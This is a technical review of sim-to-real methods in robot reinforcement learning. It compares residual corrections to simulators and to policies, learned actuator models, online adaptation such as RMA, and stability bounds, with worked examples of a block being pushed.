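### Correcting the output or the input

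A residual dynamics model, which corrects a simulator by adding a term g to its output, is more general than a residual action model, which adds a term μ to its input. If the true residual depends only on the state s and action a, then g can equal it exactly, whatever its cause. But the sum of g and the simulator's output need not be physically possible. For example, the simulator may compute that a foot rests on the floor, and g may then move the foot below the floor.

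Suppose the block is at rest on open floor and receives a push of 5 N. After 0.1 s the simulator predicts a speed of 0.5 m/s, but the real block moves at 0.3 m/s because friction opposes the push with 2 N. The output correction is −0.2 m/s, and the input correction is −2 N. Both corrections give the same result on open floor.

If the policy pushes the block into a wall with 5 N, both the real block and the simulated one stay still. An output correction learned on open floor still adds −0.2 m/s, so the corrected block slides away from the wall while the policy is pushing it forwards. An input correction learned on the same data reduces the push to 3 N, and the simulated wall holds the block in place. The simulator applies all contacts, including the wall, after the input correction, so they can override its effect.

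An output correction would need data on every kind of contact, such as recordings of walls, and a walking robot makes and breaks contact several times a second. This is the main reason to correct the input instead. The simulator already handles rigid bodies and contacts reasonably well, and an input correction leaves that part intact.

An input correction, however, can produce only movements that some action in the simulator would produce. Suppose the pusher flicks the block and lets go. The real block slows down by 2 m/s every second, while the simulated one slides on without slowing. Changing the pusher's command after the release has no effect on the block, but an output correction of −0.2 m/s per step reproduces the slowing exactly. An input correction also fails when it requires more force than the simulated motor can deliver, or when the missing force acts in a direction in which no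 motor can push.

A correction can also be limited by how often it updates. In Dao and Fern's simulator, the policy issues a command 50 times a second, while a lower-level controller computes joint torques 1,000 times a second. A correction to the command can change only at the slower rate, so they also tried a small network that corrects the torque at the faster rate. This network led to the best retrained policies in their sim-to-sim tests.

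Jeong and colleagues chose a middle course, a learned force F added to the equations of motion:

M·v̇ + c = motor torques + contact forces + F(q, v)

M describes how mass is distributed, v̇ is acceleration, c covers gravity and similar terms, and q and v are positions and velocities. The next state is always physically consistent because the simulator still computes the effects of F. F can act on any object, so it can slow down a block that the pusher has released. A learned force of −2 N on the sliding block gives the correct result on open floor, at the wall and after the release.

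They tested this on a robot arm that pushed a loose object around a basket. The learned force could apply up to 5 newton-metres at each joint and 0.03 newtons to the object. These limits are easy to choose because a force has a physical meaning. Minutes of real data were enough to improve transfer, but more data did not always help. A model fitted to 10 recordings earned about 10% less reward than one fitted to 5 because it had more to reproduce, so they trained several models on 5 recordings each. They describe the corrected simulator as accurate only near the recorded data.

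### A learned motor for a four-legged robot

One can also learn only the part of the simulator that is hardest to model. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), one of the field's clearest successes, applied this approach to ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Each of its twelve joints has a motor that drives the leg through a spring, and commands reach the motor through several layers of software that add delays. An earlier physical model of this arrangement had nearly a hundred parameters. The rigid legs and body, however, follow textbook mechanics closely, so the team kept the simulator's equations for them and replaced the simulated motors with a small neural network.

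The network predicts a joint's torque from its speed and its position error, the difference between the commanded and actual angle. It receives the current values and those from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, which help it infer what the sensors do not measure. To collect data, the team moved the robot's feet in waves of varying size and frequency and disturbed the robot by hand. Less than four minutes of this gave over a million samples, because the twelve joints are identical and all provide data. ANYmal also measures the torque at each joint, so the team could train the network on those measurements without replaying the motions in simulation.

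On movements produced by trained policies, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for an ideal motor model that delivers any torque instantly. On the real robot, a policy trained with the ideal model fell before completing a step. A policy trained with a detailed hand-written motor model, which the team had spent more than a week tuning, fell just as quickly. With policies trained using the network, ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record, and righted itself from all nine fallen positions that the team tried.

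Hwangbo and colleagues still used randomisation. They trained each policy on 30 versions of the robot, with link masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 cm, because the design drawings omit cables and electronics. The policies trained with the other two motor models had the same randomisation and still failed, so modest randomisation of masses was not enough. Wide randomisation of the delays might have prevented the failures, since the team thought mistimed delays probably caused them.

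The actuator network replaces the simulated motor instead of correcting it, so it is not strictly a residual model. It also requires torque sensors, which many cheaper robots lack. Later methods that learn from replayed movements were developed largely to avoid that requirement.

### Neural-augmented simulation

A year earlier, Golemo, Ali Taïga and colleagues had corrected the simulator's output in *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation* (2018). They were interested in backlash, the play between gear teeth that lets a joint move slightly before the motor engages. Its effect depends on which side of the gap the teeth last touched, so the same angle, speed and command can lead to different results. They therefore used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At every step, they reset the simulator to the target system's state, applied the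 same action to both and trained the network on the difference between the results.

In their sim-to-sim tests, the target was a copy of the simulator with backlash added to some joints. When the task was to push a cylinder to a given place, policies trained with the correction did as well as policies trained directly in the target. The correction needed only about 100 recorded trajectories, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 for direct training. In another task, an arm had to strike a ball into a goal beyond its reach. The policy aimed in the right direction but struck too softly. The recordings came from random movements that had seldom touched the ball, so the network had little data about contact with it.

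They then used a cheap 3D-printed arm that held a pencil as a sword and had to touch a shield held by a second arm. The training data came from about half an hour of random movement unrelated to fencing. Policies trained in the corrected simulator scored significantly better than those trained in the plain simulator. They even beat policies trained on the real arm, where training suffered because the sword kept getting stuck and the detector missed some hits. A network that replaced the whole simulator fitted the recordings well but led to poor policies.

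### Swift, the racing drone

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) modelled errors in what a robot perceives as well as in its dynamics. Their system, Swift, raced a four-rotor drone against three human champions, using only the drone's own camera, motion sensor and computer. Each lap was 75 m long and passed through seven gates.

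The drone estimates its position by following visual features from one camera image to the next, and corrects the estimate whenever it recognises a gate. At racing speed the images blur and the estimate drifts. Training with random forces can't prepare a policy for this drift, because the drone moves as expected and only its estimate is wrong.

The team measured both kinds of error by flying an early policy around the track while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. The data for both residuals came from three flights, about 50 seconds in total.

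They found that perception errors varied randomly from one flight to the next, so a single best guess would have been misleading. They modelled these errors with Gaussian processes, one for each of nine quantities (three each for position, velocity and orientation). A Gaussian process describes a family of smooth curves compatible with the data, and how probable each one is. During retraining, the simulator draws curves from this family and adds them to the policy's observations, so the simulated drift builds up and persists as the real drift does. Fresh noise at every step would largely have cancelled out, like the rapidly changing forces on the block.

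The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so one estimate was enough. For each simulated state and thrust command, the simulator finds the five most similar of 800 to 1,000 recorded samples and uses them to estimate the missing acceleration. It then adds this estimate to the acceleration it has computed, which has the same effect as adding a learned force.

Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomise the drone's dynamics. Swift does use random draws for perception, but they come from a distribution fitted to measured errors rather than from guessed ranges. The figure of 50 seconds understates the amount of real data, because the simulator's models of air resistance and motor speed already used coefficients fitted to real flights. The coefficients for air resistance came from flights on the same track.

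Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race time was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from colliding with a gate, and two from flying slower than the opponent.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared this approach in simulation with a policy trained without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a conventional planner. None of the three completed a lap once the test included either realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only their method had real data. When they gave the other methods the same model of perception errors, all three improved, but only their method reliably finished the track.

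The learned errors are specific to one drone on one track. The perception system can fail when the lighting changes, and the team suggests collecting data in more varied conditions. Repeating the loop with new flights changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds. One round was enough in this case, although a policy that changed more during retraining might have needed several.

### ASAP, an input correction for humanoids

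ASAP applied a residual action model to a whole humanoid, a 1.35 m tall Unitree G1 with 23 controlled joints in this set-up. Its policies learned to imitate human movements from video, including kicks, long jumps and athletes' celebrations. The first round of training moderately randomised friction, controller strength and delay, and included occasional pushes.

The correction is a network that takes the state and action and outputs a change to each joint's target angle. As in the method of Jeong and colleagues, the network is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for keeping the replayed robot close to the recording. It is also penalised for large corrections. If the real legs are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the network learns to weaken the simulated leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. The policy can then be trained in a simulator that reproduces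 this failure.

Gao and colleagues first measured how well different corrections reproduce recorded motion. They recorded movements in one simulator, IsaacSim, as a stand-in for the real world, and replayed the actions in another, IsaacGym. The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body parts, in millimetres.

| Correction to IsaacGym | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
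|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| System identification | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Residual dynamics model | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
| Residual action model | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

The residual action model did not reduce the error after a quarter of a second, but it had more than halved it after a full second. Gao and colleagues attribute the residual dynamics model's weaker result to overfitting, which produces small errors that grow from step to step. That model misplaced the robot in the room but predicted its pose well. With body parts measured relative to the robot's pelvis, the model's error after one second was 21.5 mm, slightly below the residual action model's 22.9 mm.

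The figure for system identification is weak evidence of what careful fitting could achieve, because the search allowed only three values for each parameter, such as 95, 100 or 105% of the nominal body mass, and did not include joint friction or delay.

The retrained policies followed the same pattern, with most of the benefit on hard movements. When the target was a third simulator, Genesis, the average error on easy movements was 125 mm with the residual action model and 127 mm with system identification. On hard movements it was 129 mm with the residual action model, 175 mm with no retraining, 186 mm with system identification and 190 mm with the residual dynamics model.

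Training the correction on 1.5-second stretches gave the most accurate replay, but training it on one-second stretches gave the best policy. Increasing the data tenfold, from 4,300 to 43,000 samples, reduced the policy's error by only 0.65%.

#### Recorded errors against random noise

Gao and colleagues tested whether the learned correction helps merely by disturbing the policy during training, as randomisation does. They retrained policies with random noise on the actions in place of the correction, at strengths from 0.025 to 0.4. Noise of up to 0.2 reduced the error in Genesis compared with no retraining, but the learned correction reduced it further, to 126 mm. The error with noise was 150 mm according to the paper's text and 173 mm according to a figure caption, and these can't both be the result for the best noise level. The learned correction did better in either case, but the size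 of its advantage is uncertain by a factor of about two.

The learned corrections also support the claim that simulator errors have structure. Corrections for the differences between IsaacGym and IsaacSim were larger in the legs than in the arms, and largest at the ankles and knees. They also differed between the left and right sides, a pattern that noise of equal size on every joint can't reproduce. Some of that asymmetry presumably comes from the recorded movements, since both simulators model the same robot.

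The test supports only the claim that learned corrections beat action noise, which is one kind of randomisation. As the formula appears in the paper, the noise is never negative, so on average it pushes every joint's target in one direction. A stronger baseline would have drawn a different motor strength for each joint and held it fixed for an episode. A lasting force similarly prepared the block's policy better than a rapidly changing one.

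#### The real robot

On the real G1, retraining reduced the average error on a kick from 61.2 to 50.2 mm. Retraining a policy for LeBron James's "Silencer" celebration, a movement that was not in the correction's training data, reduced the error from 159 to 112 mm.

The only baseline on the real robot was the policy from before retraining. The reductions of 18% and 30% therefore show that the whole procedure helped, but not how much of the improvement came from the learned correction and how much from extra training, or whether system identification would have done as well. The sim-to-sim tests include those comparisons, but only for differences between simulators.

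The real experiment also used a much smaller correction than the simulated ones. In simulation, a correction for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded motion clips. Collecting that many on hardware was impractical because fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, for which 100 clips were enough. They chose the ankles partly because the G1 moves them through a mechanical linkage that is hard to model. They also needed a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that tracks the robot's position and speed.

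Residual learning is supposed to need little real data, and it needed little for Swift and ANYmal. For a humanoid, though, the jumps that would be most informative to record are also the most likely to break the robot.

### Reducing the cost of the data

Dao and Fern remove the need for motion capture by comparing sorted lists of joint angles instead of matching the simulation to the recording moment by moment. They sort all the angles that a joint passed through on the real robot by size, do the same for the simulated joint, and average the differences between the two lists. They repeat this for joint speeds and the policy's actions, then choose the correction that minimises the total. The comparison ignores when each angle occurred, so the real and simulated robots do not have to start in the same state or stay synchronised. Less than five minutes of data from a real four-legged robot was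 enough to reduce its sideways drift substantially, even when it walked on two legs.

Other work divides the correction into smaller parts. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), a follow-up to ASAP, groups similar movements and trains a separate residual action model for each group, using just over a hundred real recordings in total. It reports that these specialised corrections were more accurate than a single general one. *RoboPSer* (2026) teaches a robot hand to spin a pen, and gives each finger joint its own correction based on that joint's recent history. Instead of using reinforcement learning in step 4, it first trains a neural network to imitate the simulator. The training algorithm can then trace errors over 16 steps back through that network to the corrections.

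### Fitting a physical motor model instead

If most of the error comes from the motors, a better physical model of them may make a neural correction unnecessary. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* fits such a model using a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each motor parameter would change the simulated movement. The training algorithm uses this information to adjust friction, delay, armature and similar quantities until the simulated joint follows the recorded one. Like ASAP, the method works without torque sensors. It needs only the commanded angles and the measured angles and speeds.

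The fitted motor model's average error in joint angle was as low as 7.54 milliradians (about 0.4 degrees) on recordings held back from the fitting, compared with 14.20 milliradians for a model trained on torque measurements from a test stand. Most of the test-stand data came from motors turning at a steady speed, so it provided little information about starting, stopping and reversing. In ten runs on a real walking robot, a policy trained with the fitted motor model travelled 46% farther on average than one trained with the default motor model, and turned off course 75% less.

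The paper describes a trade-off between fitting physical parameters and learning a neural correction, as methods like ASAP do. A fitted friction coefficient has a physical meaning, and an engineer can check it against the hardware or test it under extreme conditions. A neural correction can represent effects that depend on the motor's recent history and that no one has modelled explicitly, but it may overfit the recordings and is hard to check beyond them. The paper's method can also fit a neural motor model, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the two in advance. The walking experiment compared the method only with the default motor model, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

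## The case for correcting the agent on the real system

Training with domain randomisation or learned corrections to a simulator ends before the robot starts work. Supporters of correction on the real system think this is too early, because no set of training conditions includes everything a robot will meet. They want the agent to keep correcting itself once it is working, using the errors that occur on the real system.

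The elastic cord in the block example is one such surprise. After three metres, the cord and friction together oppose the block with 5 N, so it needs a push of 6 N to keep accelerating at 1 m/s². The policy trained with random forces never had to push with more than 4 N, and a correction learned from short recordings does not account for the cord. An agent that keeps comparing the block's speed with the target speed can find the extra force it needs by trial and error, without knowing what causes the drag.

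Real robots encounter conditions outside their training ranges. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) trained a four-legged robot's policy with varied loads, disturbances and terrain, up to a terrain difficulty of 0.90 on a scale that ends at 1. The policy still failed on terrain far enough beyond that limit.

An agent can correct itself by adding a learned term to its actions, by inferring the current dynamics from its recent motion, or by updating a model of its own dynamics and retraining in that model.

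### Adding a correction to an existing controller

A residual policy adds a learned correction, the residual, to the action of an existing controller, the base. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) gave the method its name. Training adjusts only the residual's parameters, so the learning algorithm needs no information about how the base computes its action. The base can be a neural network, a planner or a few hand-written rules. The algorithm treats it as part of the environment. At each step, the algorithm chooses a residual, the machine executes the sum of the residual and the base action, and the algorithm receives a reward. Any reinforcement learning method for continuous actions will therefore work.

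The residual network starts with its last layer set to zero, so at first the robot behaves exactly as the base does. Training can still make the robot perform worse than a good base, because the algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and a poor critic can make the residual worse. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the critic alone for a while before letting the residual change. Performance still dropped early in training before it recovered, but the drop was smaller when they trained the critic alone for longer.

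They tested the method on simulated robot arms whose controllers had known faults. The table gives approximate success rates for five of their six tasks.

| Task | Fault in the base controller | Base alone | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | Searches too coarsely for good pushes | 50% | 100% |
| Push a slippery cube | Expects over five times the friction | 45% | 100% |
| Pick up and place a cube | Overreacts, so the arm oscillates | 50% | 100% |
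| Drag a cube with a hook | Expects exact position readings | 15% | 80% |
| Drag odd objects over bumps | Expects a cube on a flat table | 55% | just under 80% |

Learning without a base also solved the first three tasks, although picking and placing took nearly ten times as much practice. It made no progress on the hook task, because the only reward came when the object reached the target, and a robot moving at random does not pick up a hook and drag the object with it.

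Part of the benefit is better exploration. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) describes the method as biasing exploration towards the states that the base policy visits. Silver and colleagues tested whether this accounts for the whole benefit by training a complete new policy while the base policy chose some of the actions. The new policy usually did better than one trained without help, but worse than the residual. On the noisy hook task it did very badly, while the residual reached 80%. They suggest that the correction is easier to learn than the whole behaviour.

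These experiments had no reality gap, since each residual was trained and tested in the same simulator. But they do show that a residual can correct quite different kinds of faults. Correcting the simulator's dynamics would not help a controller that treats noisy position readings as accurate.

### The first real robots

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, trained a residual on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. Moving a gripper to a chosen position is a solved problem, so an ordinary controller did that. The residual handled friction and contact, which are hard to model.

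The hand-written controller and the version with a residual both succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were in their expected positions. When the experimenters turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the residual version in 15 of 20. The residual version had learned to nudge the blocks gently into line, which is difficult to program by hand. Training took about 8,000 actions, or three hours.

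Without the controller, reinforcement learning was slower and moved the arm through a wider range of positions, which Johannink and colleagues regard as a possible danger on real machines. A good base controller makes exploration both faster and safer because the robot practises near behaviour that already works.

In one experiment, a residual added to a base policy trained in simulation solved the real task in under 1,000 actions, with the two standing blocks fixed in place.

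TossingBot applies the idea to a textbook formula. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019), in *TossingBot*, built an arm that picks objects from a bin and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. The arm always releases upwards at 45 degrees, so only the speed v remains to be chosen. For a box at horizontal distance d from the release point and a height h below it, the equations for a falling point give

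v² = g·d² / (d + h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A box 1.5 m away at release height needs about 3.8 m/s. The formula leaves out air resistance, which slows a ping-pong ball considerably. It also assumes that the gripper holds the object at its centre of mass. A screwdriver gripped near its tip swings outwards and leaves the hand faster than planned.

A neural network predicts a correction to the throwing speed based on the object and the intended grasp. The robot trains itself by tracking where each object lands. Even a miss is useful, because it shows how far that speed carries that object. The finished system threw with 85% accuracy and made more than 500 successful picks an hour. It also handled new objects and new target positions. Much of its ability to handle new positions comes from the formula, which already accounts for distance, so the network has to learn only what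 the formula leaves out.

### SPARR: half an hour of real practice

*SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to fit small parts together. A policy trained in simulation for this kind of task succeeds on real parts up to about 80% of the time, but factories typically need 95% or more.

The base policy trains in simulation for 25 million steps, which takes no more than a day. Its inputs are the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position and an estimate of where the part must go. On the real robot that estimate is off by up to a millimetre, which is a lot for a plug less than a centimetre across. The residual policy therefore receives images from two wrist cameras, the forces on the gripper and the base policy's current action instead. It doesn't receive the estimated goal, so errors in that estimate can't affect it directly. The cameras also show details that the simulated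 parts lack, such as manufacturing defects.

For each task, the procedure on the real robot is as follows:

1. Run the base policy with small random changes to its actions until it has succeeded 20 times, and keep those 20 recordings.
2. Train the residual for half an hour, drawing half of each batch of data from the recordings and half from its own attempts.
3. Add any new success to the recordings if it was faster than the median recording.

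At 15 actions a second, half an hour allows at most 27,000 actions, about a thousandth of what the base used in simulation.

Over ten tasks, SPARR succeeded in 95 to 100% of trials. Its average success rate was 38.4% higher than the base policy's in relative terms, which implies that the base policy succeeded about 70% of the time. SPARR also finished 29.7% faster. A method that learned a complete policy from the same 20 recordings and half hour did poorly. Another method, in which a person demonstrated and intervened throughout, was about as reliable as SPARR and faster.

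The ten tasks favour the method somewhat, because Guo and colleagues chose them from a set of 100 for base success rates above 99% in simulation. They also tried three assembly tasks from a standard industrial test board, using base policies trained on other parts. The base policies succeeded in 40 to 70% of trials, and residuals raised the average success rate by 74.5% in relative terms. With residuals, a rectangular peg went in every time, although its base policy had been trained only on a round one. A 4 mm round peg went in only 80% of the time, partly because the hole in the shiny board was barely visible to the cameras. Each residual was trained on the parts it was tested with, so the tasks were new only to the base policies.

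A harder test moved the socket 2 cm from where the residual was trained. SPARR still did 38.6% better than the base on average across the positions, with a small loss at the extremes. Guo and colleagues attribute that loss to the base, which may act differently in a new position and so need corrections that the residual has not learned.

### When the base is badly wrong

Guo and colleagues concede that the residual can't compensate for a base that almost never succeeds on the real system. A base that succeeds 70% of the time needs about 29 attempts to produce 20 successes, while one that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 2,000. At ten seconds each, those 2,000 attempts would take about five and a half hours, nearly all of it spent on failed insertions, before training starts.

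Silver and colleagues are more hopeful about weak bases and describe their actions as "hints" to guide exploration. Their residual started from a base with 15% success on the noisy hook task, but it trained in simulation, where practice is very easy to get.

Designers often limit the size of the residual's correction so that it can't do anything drastic. If the base pushes the block 4 N too weakly and the residual can add only 2 N, the push will still be at least 2 N too weak however much the residual learns. A looser limit would allow the full correction, but also the mistakes the designer wanted to prevent.

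### A residual that never practises on the robot

A residual policy can learn entirely in simulation, without data on real errors. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) trained one this way in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* and added it to a vision-language-action model on a real arm. The model had learned by imitating people, and its small mistakes tended to accumulate until it reached positions that no demonstration covered.

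A residual trained on simulated pictures may not work with real ones, so Kim and colleagues give theirs the position and orientation of the relevant objects, the state of the arm and the base's current action. On the real robot, separate software estimates the object positions from a camera. To prepare the residual for errors in these estimates, they shift each position by up to 5 mm during training and hide it 10% of the time. When the software loses track of an object, the robot hides its position in the same way.

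Training the residual in simulation also requires a base model there. The team recorded 30 demonstrations per task on the real robot, replayed the same movements in simulation and trained a second copy of the model on the replays. Because both copies learned from the same movements, they make similar mistakes, such as hovering above a cube or stopping short of it. The residual could therefore learn in simulation to correct the mistakes the model makes on the real robot.

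| Task (20 real trials each) | Base model | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 7 | 17 |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 9 | 16 |
| Stack two cubes | 7 | 15 |
| Close a drawer | 14 | 20 |
| Stand a cup upright | 5 | 8 |

Overall success rose from 42% to 76%, mostly because of the choice of inputs. A residual that used simulated pictures reached 47%, and one trained on full simulator data and then used to train a picture-based network reached 46%. Without the training for position errors and lost objects, the object-based residual reached only 52%.

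This differs from what SPARR achieved. The residual corrects the base's imprecise movements by reacting to where things are at each moment, but it has no information about errors in the simulator's physics. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in friction or in the give of the gripper may lead to poor corrections, and that the residual can't bring the arm back from states far outside the base's training. These limits may explain the small gain on the cup task, although that task was also among the hardest in simulation.

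### Inferring the dynamics from recent motion

A policy can also adapt without learning on the real system if it can work out the current conditions as it runs. This approach combines easily with domain randomisation. Shi compares domain randomisation to robust control, where one fixed controller tolerates every case, and this approach to adaptive control, where the controller changes with the case.

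For example, if a 3 N push accelerates the 1 kg block at only 1 m/s², an outside force of 2 N must be opposing it. A history-conditioned policy, which reads its recent observations and actions, can learn to infer this force. If the mass also varies, the policy needs pushes of at least two sizes to tell a heavier block from one with more drag.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues built the best-known version, Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*, 2021), for a 12 kg four-legged robot. They trained it in two stages, both in simulation.

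The first stage trains a "teacher" policy, which receives 17 numbers that no real robot has access to. They describe conditions such as friction, load and motor strength. A small network compresses them into eight numbers, called z, and the policy uses z and the robot's state to choose an action. Reinforcement learning trains the network and the policy together, so z comes to represent the aspects of the conditions that should change the robot's behaviour.

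The second stage trains a "student" to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator knows the true z, so this is ordinary supervised learning that minimises

‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the student's estimate. The robot walks using ẑ while the student trains. Otherwise the student would see only the smooth walking that a perfect z produces, and would not know what to do after a stumble. On the real robot, the student updates ẑ ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

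The estimate doesn't have to be physically correct. If two conditions affect the robot's motion in the same way, the student can't distinguish them, but the same action suits both. Inaccurate estimates can still make the policy perform worse, so *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) added a third stage for the two-legged robot Cassie, in which the policy trains further on the student's imperfect estimates and learns to allow for their errors.

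Kumar and colleagues' robot walked on sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. It had not encountered sinking ground, vegetation or stairs in training. This is good evidence that adaptation can cope with some effects missing from the simulator.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a limit, however, which is that the training situations "should encompass" what the robot will meet. The student learns to recognise conditions only from examples in the randomised simulator. Soft sand presumably affects the legs much as some mixture of rough terrain, friction and weak motors does, so the student finds a z that works. If an effect resembles no such mixture, there is no suitable z. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues tested only slightly beyond the training ranges, for example with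 a load of 7 kg after training with up to 6 kg.

Better inference would not remove this limit. Suppose the outside force on the block is −5 N and the student estimates it perfectly. The policy still needs to push with 6 N, which it never did in training.

### Retraining in flight

Changing the policy itself requires retraining, and ordinary reinforcement learning is too slow to do that during a flight. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) retrain a four-rotor drone's policy in a few seconds by running three processes at once. The first flies the drone with the latest policy and records what happens. The second learns a residual dynamics model from the recordings, and the third retrains the policy in a simulator corrected with that model.

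The deliberately crude simulator treats the drone as a point that accelerates with its thrust and turns exactly as commanded. The residual is the measured acceleration minus the simulated one, and three small networks learn to predict it from the last two to five seconds of flight. The average of their predictions goes into the simulator. ASAP and Swift used the same basic loop, but with data collection, retraining and deployment in separate stages.

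The speed comes from a differentiable simulator. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good changes to a policy by trying many variations and comparing noisy results. In a differentiable simulator, each state is a smooth function of the previous state and action, so the chain rule gives the effect of every policy parameter on the total reward. Pan and colleagues save more time by using the learned residual to predict the motion but applying the chain rule only to the crude model. Including the residual in this calculation took about 30% longer and brought no clear benefit.

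The system updates the residual every three seconds and the policy every five seconds. One policy update uses 45,000 simulated steps and takes about 1.5 seconds. The paper's claim of adaptation "within 5 seconds" refers to the computing time for three updates, but in flight the drone needs 10 to 15 seconds to adapt.

They compared the method with two others in a sim-to-sim test, using a more realistic drone simulator. L1-MPC repeatedly replans its movements while estimating any outside disturbance. DATT, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, takes the same kind of estimate as an input. Its training included random disturbances of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The table gives the average distance from the target, in metres, while hovering under constant disturbances along all three axes.

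| Method | None | 0.5 m/s² per axis | 2 m/s² per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no adaptation | 0.128 | 0.328 | 1.228 |
| L1-MPC | 0.091 | 0.134 | 0.552 |
| DATT | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Learning on the Fly | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.105 |

Under the strongest disturbance, the new method's error was 81% lower than L1-MPC's and 55% lower than DATT's. Within DATT's training range, though, the two learned methods performed equally well, and DATT needed no retraining. On a circle without a disturbance, DATT's error was 0.058 m and the new method's was 0.167 m. Under the strongest disturbance, DATT crashed on both the circle and a figure of eight, even though it had an estimate of the disturbance. This is to be expected of a policy that had not been trained on a disturbance that large.

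The team attached a stand to a small real drone, raising its mass from 190 to 260 g, and blew air at it with a fan. The policy adapted within two or three updates. A policy also recovered its figure of eight on a 600 g drone. The percentages above do not come from these flights. The drones relied on external cameras to measure their motion and on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so the method is some way from working outdoors.

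It also adapts too slowly to correct for brief disturbances. In another simulated test, a disturbance reversed direction every 15 seconds, and the policy caught up within two updates each time. But a two-second gust would be over before the next policy was ready.

### Safety during learning

The simplest objection to learning on the real system is that the learner makes mistakes there. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection against earlier methods that adapt to each new place by collecting data in it. They argue that on rocky ground, even three to five minutes of walking with an unsuitable policy could wreck the robot.

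The successes with practice on real robots are consistent with this worry. Johannink's, Zeng's and Guo's robots were all fixed arms that didn't have to keep their balance, and a failed attempt meant a toppled block, a missed box or a jammed plug. A base policy that works most of the time reduces the number of failures, but SPARR's still failed in about three attempts out of ten.

Pan and colleagues move the trial and error into the simulator, so the real drone never takes an action just to see what happens. But the drone flies each new policy as soon as it is ready, so a bad update would take effect immediately. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a legged robot more slowly. It uses real trajectories only to adjust a learned dynamics model, then retrains the policy entirely inside that model. This leaves time to check the new policy before the robot runs it, but the robot adapts between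 runs instead of during them.

### Where the reward comes from

A simulator can compute a reward from the exact position of everything in it, but on the real system somebody has to measure success. Johannink and colleagues needed a carefully arranged camera system to track the blocks, and they list this as a limitation. SPARR counts an attempt as successful when the gripper is within 3 mm and 5 degrees of its goal. A person had recorded the true goals by guiding the arm through each insertion, although Guo and colleagues describe the training as free of human supervision.

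A simple success signal is also hard to learn from, and richer ones can mislead the agent, as when it is rewarded for moving the plug closer to its goal but a wall of the socket is in the way. This is another reason to start with a good base, which occasionally succeeds and so gives the residual successes to learn to repeat.

The objection is much weaker against the other methods. RMA needs no reward on the robot because the student only observes. Pan and colleagues compute the reward inside the simulator, so the real drone only has to supply its measured motion. Measuring how a drone moved is much easier than judging whether, say, a cable is firmly seated.

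### Stability

Engineers can often prove that a conventional controller keeps a system near its target. Adding a neural network's correction, the residual, to the controller's output seems to invalidate that proof. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, recover part of it by limiting the size of the residual.

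The block illustrates the argument. Let e be the amount by which its speed lags behind the target. The base pushes with 1 + 4e newtons, so it pushes harder as the lag grows. Friction takes away 2 N, and the lag settles at 0.5 m/s, where the push is 3 N. Now add a residual that can never exceed 2 N in either direction. At best it supplies the missing 2 N and removes the lag. At worst it pulls back with 2 N, and the lag settles at 1 m/s. Nothing the network learns can make it larger. In general the lag settles within

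(largest model error + largest residual) / 4

where 4 is the strength of the base's response. Yonezawa and colleagues prove a similar bound for any linear controller that stabilises the simplified model it was designed from. The designer can calculate it before training and choose the limit on the residual accordingly.

The proof assumes that the model error has a known maximum. A constant friction force satisfies this assumption, but the elastic cord pulls harder the farther the block goes. Yonezawa and colleagues justify the assumption for the system's normal operating region and the range of parameters used in training. An unanticipated effect could push the error above that maximum, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

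The researchers used a test bench that imitates a car's powertrain, with play between its parts. They trained the residual in simulation with masses, damping and play varied by 50% either way, then ran it on the bench without adjustment. With 5 mm of play, the tracking error was 11% lower than with the conventional controller alone and 42% lower than with a policy trained by domain randomisation without a base controller. With 7.5 mm, the advantage over the conventional controller shrank to 2%. Some overshoot remained, which the researchers attribute to friction and spring behaviour absent from the simulator. Like any other policy trained only in simulation, a residual trained there gets no training on effects the simulator leaves out.

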